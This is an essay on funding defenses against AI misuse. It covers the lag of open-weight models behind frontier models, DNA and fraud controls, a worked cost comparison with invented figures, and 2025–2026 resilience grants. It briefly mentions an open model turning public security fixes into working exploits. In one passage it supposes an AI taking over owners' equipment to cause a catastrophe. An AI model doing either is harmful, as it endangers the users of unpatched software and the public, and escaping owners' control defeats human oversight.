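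Where installation or repair limits progress, some of the money spent on finding more problems is wasted. Suppose the maintainers of some open-source programs can fix 100 flaws a month and already receive 700 reports. Another 700 reports wouldn't lead to more fixes, though they might help maintainers find more serious flaws to fix first. Paying for more maintainers or better testing would help more.

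Getting security fixes to users faster would help too. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a free Chinese model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

If attackers need scarce materials, defenders can control their sale. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single body can set and enforce the rules. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because code is easy to copy. It had more success with online gambling. A 2006 law barred American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Some people got around it, but it kept a large American market from growing. Defenders can intervene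 in a similar way at DNA suppliers, sellers of chemical ingredients and banks that hold money mules' accounts.

### The adaptation window

Defenders have some warning of what criminals will soon be able to do, because new abilities usually appear first in leading models whose makers control access. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner calls the time before the same ability is widely available an "adaptation buffer". Toner doubts that governments could keep an ability from criminals indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. If a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, the traces in the soil of a large plot would eventually be enough, and inspectors would have to watch every landowner.

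In 2026, several organisations estimated the length of this window by measuring how far the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Estimate | Abilities compared | Months behind |
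|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack | 6 to 7 |

AISI gave the models 70 short security tasks and several simulated networks to break into. One of the attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI looked for an earlier closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between the two releases. AISI had previously found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the window for cyberattack seems to have shortened. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a gap of about three months for AI abilities in general, so the window isn't clearly shrinking for every ability.

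The next window before open models catch up could be longer. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyberattack ability so far, in Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it can't tell from its estimate how soon open models will match them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, performed significantly below the newest leading models.

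A free model may also be hard to use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far too many for an ordinary computer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that which models a small hospital can run depends on its computers' memory and chips, and on the work of fitting a model into its systems. A gang that rents powerful computers might therefore use a new open model before the hospital does.

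Few of the defenses in these cases can be put in place within four to eight months. Moderna's vaccine took about 11 months, the new American rule on DNA screening will take about as long to take full effect, and a school or hospital may take ten years to replace old equipment. If a defense takes years to build, its funders have to act on a forecast, before any model has shown the dangerous ability.

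Toner counts the window from when people can clearly see an ability coming, so better forecasts lengthen it. Toner thought the window had already opened for AI that helps beginners make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's warning that its models were close to giving meaningful help. A later trial by Active Site found no clear increase in how many beginners finished the core tasks, so defenders may have had more time than the warning suggested.

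Delaying the release of open versions also lengthens the window, and Toner supports a delay of a year or two at most. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that holding back a leading model also delays its benefits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that limits on access can gain a few months at most, which makes investment in resilience more urgent.

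### Weighing speed against severity

AI may speed up fraud more than biological attack, but a pandemic could do far more damage. Suppose a foundation with $100 million must choose between two proposals. One would build a system for banks to warn one another about suspicious accounts. The other would buy reusable respirators for nurses, drivers and other essential workers. The figures in this example are invented.

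| | Bank warnings | Respirators |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Fraud | Deliberate pandemic costing $10 trillion |
| Average yearly damage before AI | $20 billion | $5 billion (chance of 1 in 2,000) |
| Average yearly damage with AI | $30 billion | $10 billion (chance of 1 in 1,000) |
| Share of damage the project prevents | 1% | 1% |
| Average yearly saving | $300 million | $100 million |

On these figures, the bank warnings are three times as valuable, even though AI has doubled the danger of a deliberate pandemic and increased fraud by only half. How much damage each project would prevent matters more than how much AI has increased the harm.

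But respirators also work in natural pandemics. If one has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and does the same damage, the respirators save another $1 billion a year on average. Their total saving is then $1.1 billion a year, almost four times that of the bank warnings, and most of it is unrelated to AI.

The foundation should also ask who else would pay. Banks that have to refund victims already have a reason to build a warning system. If there is a 70% chance that they would build the same system without the grant, the grant's expected contribution falls from $300 million to $90 million a year.

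The least certain figure is the chance of a deliberate pandemic. Olvera's two experts differed by a factor of roughly 100 on how many people at American universities could misuse the genetic code of viruses. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the respirators prevent only $10 million a year in losses from deliberate pandemics, and if it is 1 in 100, they prevent $1 billion. The respirators come out ahead in both cases because they also protect against natural pandemics. A protection that is useful even without an attack is a safer choice when nobody can estimate the chance of one.

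A loss of $10 billion every year also has the same average cost as a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $10 trillion. A society can absorb the smaller loss and learn from it, which is a reason to give the pandemic more weight than it has in the table. If the foundation could afford both projects, it would make sense to order the respirators first, because they take longer to make.

### Objections to relying on defensive technology

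Whether a tool is defensive often depends on who uses it. In autumn 2026, attackers used software written to help security teams test their own networks. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar, and military censors let him publish his work because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used it to help design a stealth bomber.

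The objection doesn't apply equally to every technology, since a respirator is much harder to turn into a weapon than a flaw-finding model. Sandberg thinks differential development works best with simple technologies that act directly on the problem, and worst with general-purpose ones, whose effects are hard to predict. By that standard, filtering the air in schools is a safer investment than releasing a better flaw-finding model.

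Defenses can also provoke rivals. A country that can shoot down missiles may seem able to attack first and survive the weakened retaliation, so its rival may build more missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defenses by treaty in 1972 partly for this reason. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt. 1*, a post on the blog The Course Correct, gives an invented example in which a country builds impassable walls against one neighbor's army. Another neighbor has a contagious biological weapon but has never used it for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls make such spread much less likely, so that neighbor is more tempted to use the weapon.

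The danger that a defense will start an arms race is greatest between states. A lone terrorist doesn't respond to cleaner air in a city by starting one, and The Course Correct accepts that defenses are more straightforward against such attackers. Governments can reduce the danger by sharing vaccines and other protections with rivals, since a rival has less to fear from a defense it also has.

People have often been wrong about what a new technology would do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. Sandberg argues that some effects are easier to foresee, especially when the danger follows from a technology's basic purpose, when it improves in small steps or when it spreads slowly. He adds that people often agree about what would make something safer even when they disagree about whether it is good. A single funder can get a useful defense built even if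 all the others misjudge it, but it can also pay for something dangerous that it believes is defensive.

Some AI safety researchers told Buterin that his program would be too slow if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. He found this the most convincing criticism and now supports making people legally liable for harm done with AI. He also suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give a company a strong reason to replace an old server, though a small clinic might not be able to afford either a new server or the damages. If liability were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

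Institutions may matter more than new defensive technology. The Course Correct argues that people who worry about catastrophes put too much effort into such technology and too little into institutions that build alliances, investigate threats and stop attackers. RAND similarly argues that resilience depends less on how companies develop AI models than on how and where people use them. Much of the evidence from fraud and DNA screening supports the case for institutions. A refund rule, a law that covers every DNA supplier and a policy of calling back before making large payments all require little new technology.

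In their announcement of the 2022 paper, Sandbrink and colleagues see merit in treating methods and institutional design as technology. This would bring refund rules into the plan, but a funder would still have to divide its money between rules and devices. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) broadens the choice to measures that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage. A funder who looks only for defenses could miss measures such as refunds for fraud victims or practice at running a hospital without its computers.

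However, it is politically easier to launch a laboratory to develop inventions than to impose a new restriction. Sandberg notes that researchers welcome new money but resist limits on their work.

### What funders paid for in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's restructuring in autumn 2025 gave its nonprofit foundation access to much more money. The foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* said in March 2026 that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion across all its programs over the next year. Its first resilience grants, reported in Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026), also cover the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people.

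In September, OpenAI made a separate commitment of US$1 billion to cyberdefence. The company will first help operators of essential services in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) describes the main British commitments.

| Funder and purpose | Amount | Form |
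|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience (June 2026) | Over $130 million | Grants |
| OpenAI, cyber defense (September 2026) | $1 billion | Subsidised AI tools, training, technical help |
| Nvidia, British AI safety research (October 2026) | $250 million | Computing power |
| British government, AI Biosecurity Lab (October 2026) | £100 million | Public money |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, the same laboratory (October 2026) | Up to £200 million | AI credits, model access, technical support |

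Much of this support is in the form of AI. Up to two-thirds of the British laboratory's £300 million is AI credits, access and technical support, which can be used for analysis but not to hire nurses or buy filters. The credits may also cost the companies less than their face value and bring them future customers.

The laboratory will begin with early detection of biological threats and faster work on vaccines and treatments. It will work with the British medicines regulator on how to regulate AI-designed medicines, which could ease an institutional limit. As of October the government had not named a director, a site or a start date.

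*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* introduced OpenAI's biological program in May. The program gives approved developers and American government partners access to a specialised model, which suits work limited by information, such as designing a vaccine.

The foundation's plans give more weight to physical limits. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says the foundation will favor biological defenses that work against many pathogens, including protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. But the first grants are small compared with the physical need. American officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion N95s. If each cost $1, the $130 million in grants would buy less than 4% of them. The money could achieve more if it were spent on better designs or on persuading governments to build stockpiles.

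Better forecasts cost much less. The Hewlett Foundation gave researchers $3.4 million to study how well AI models' test scores predict what people can do in a real biology laboratory, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. Two trials like Active Site's would cost slightly more.
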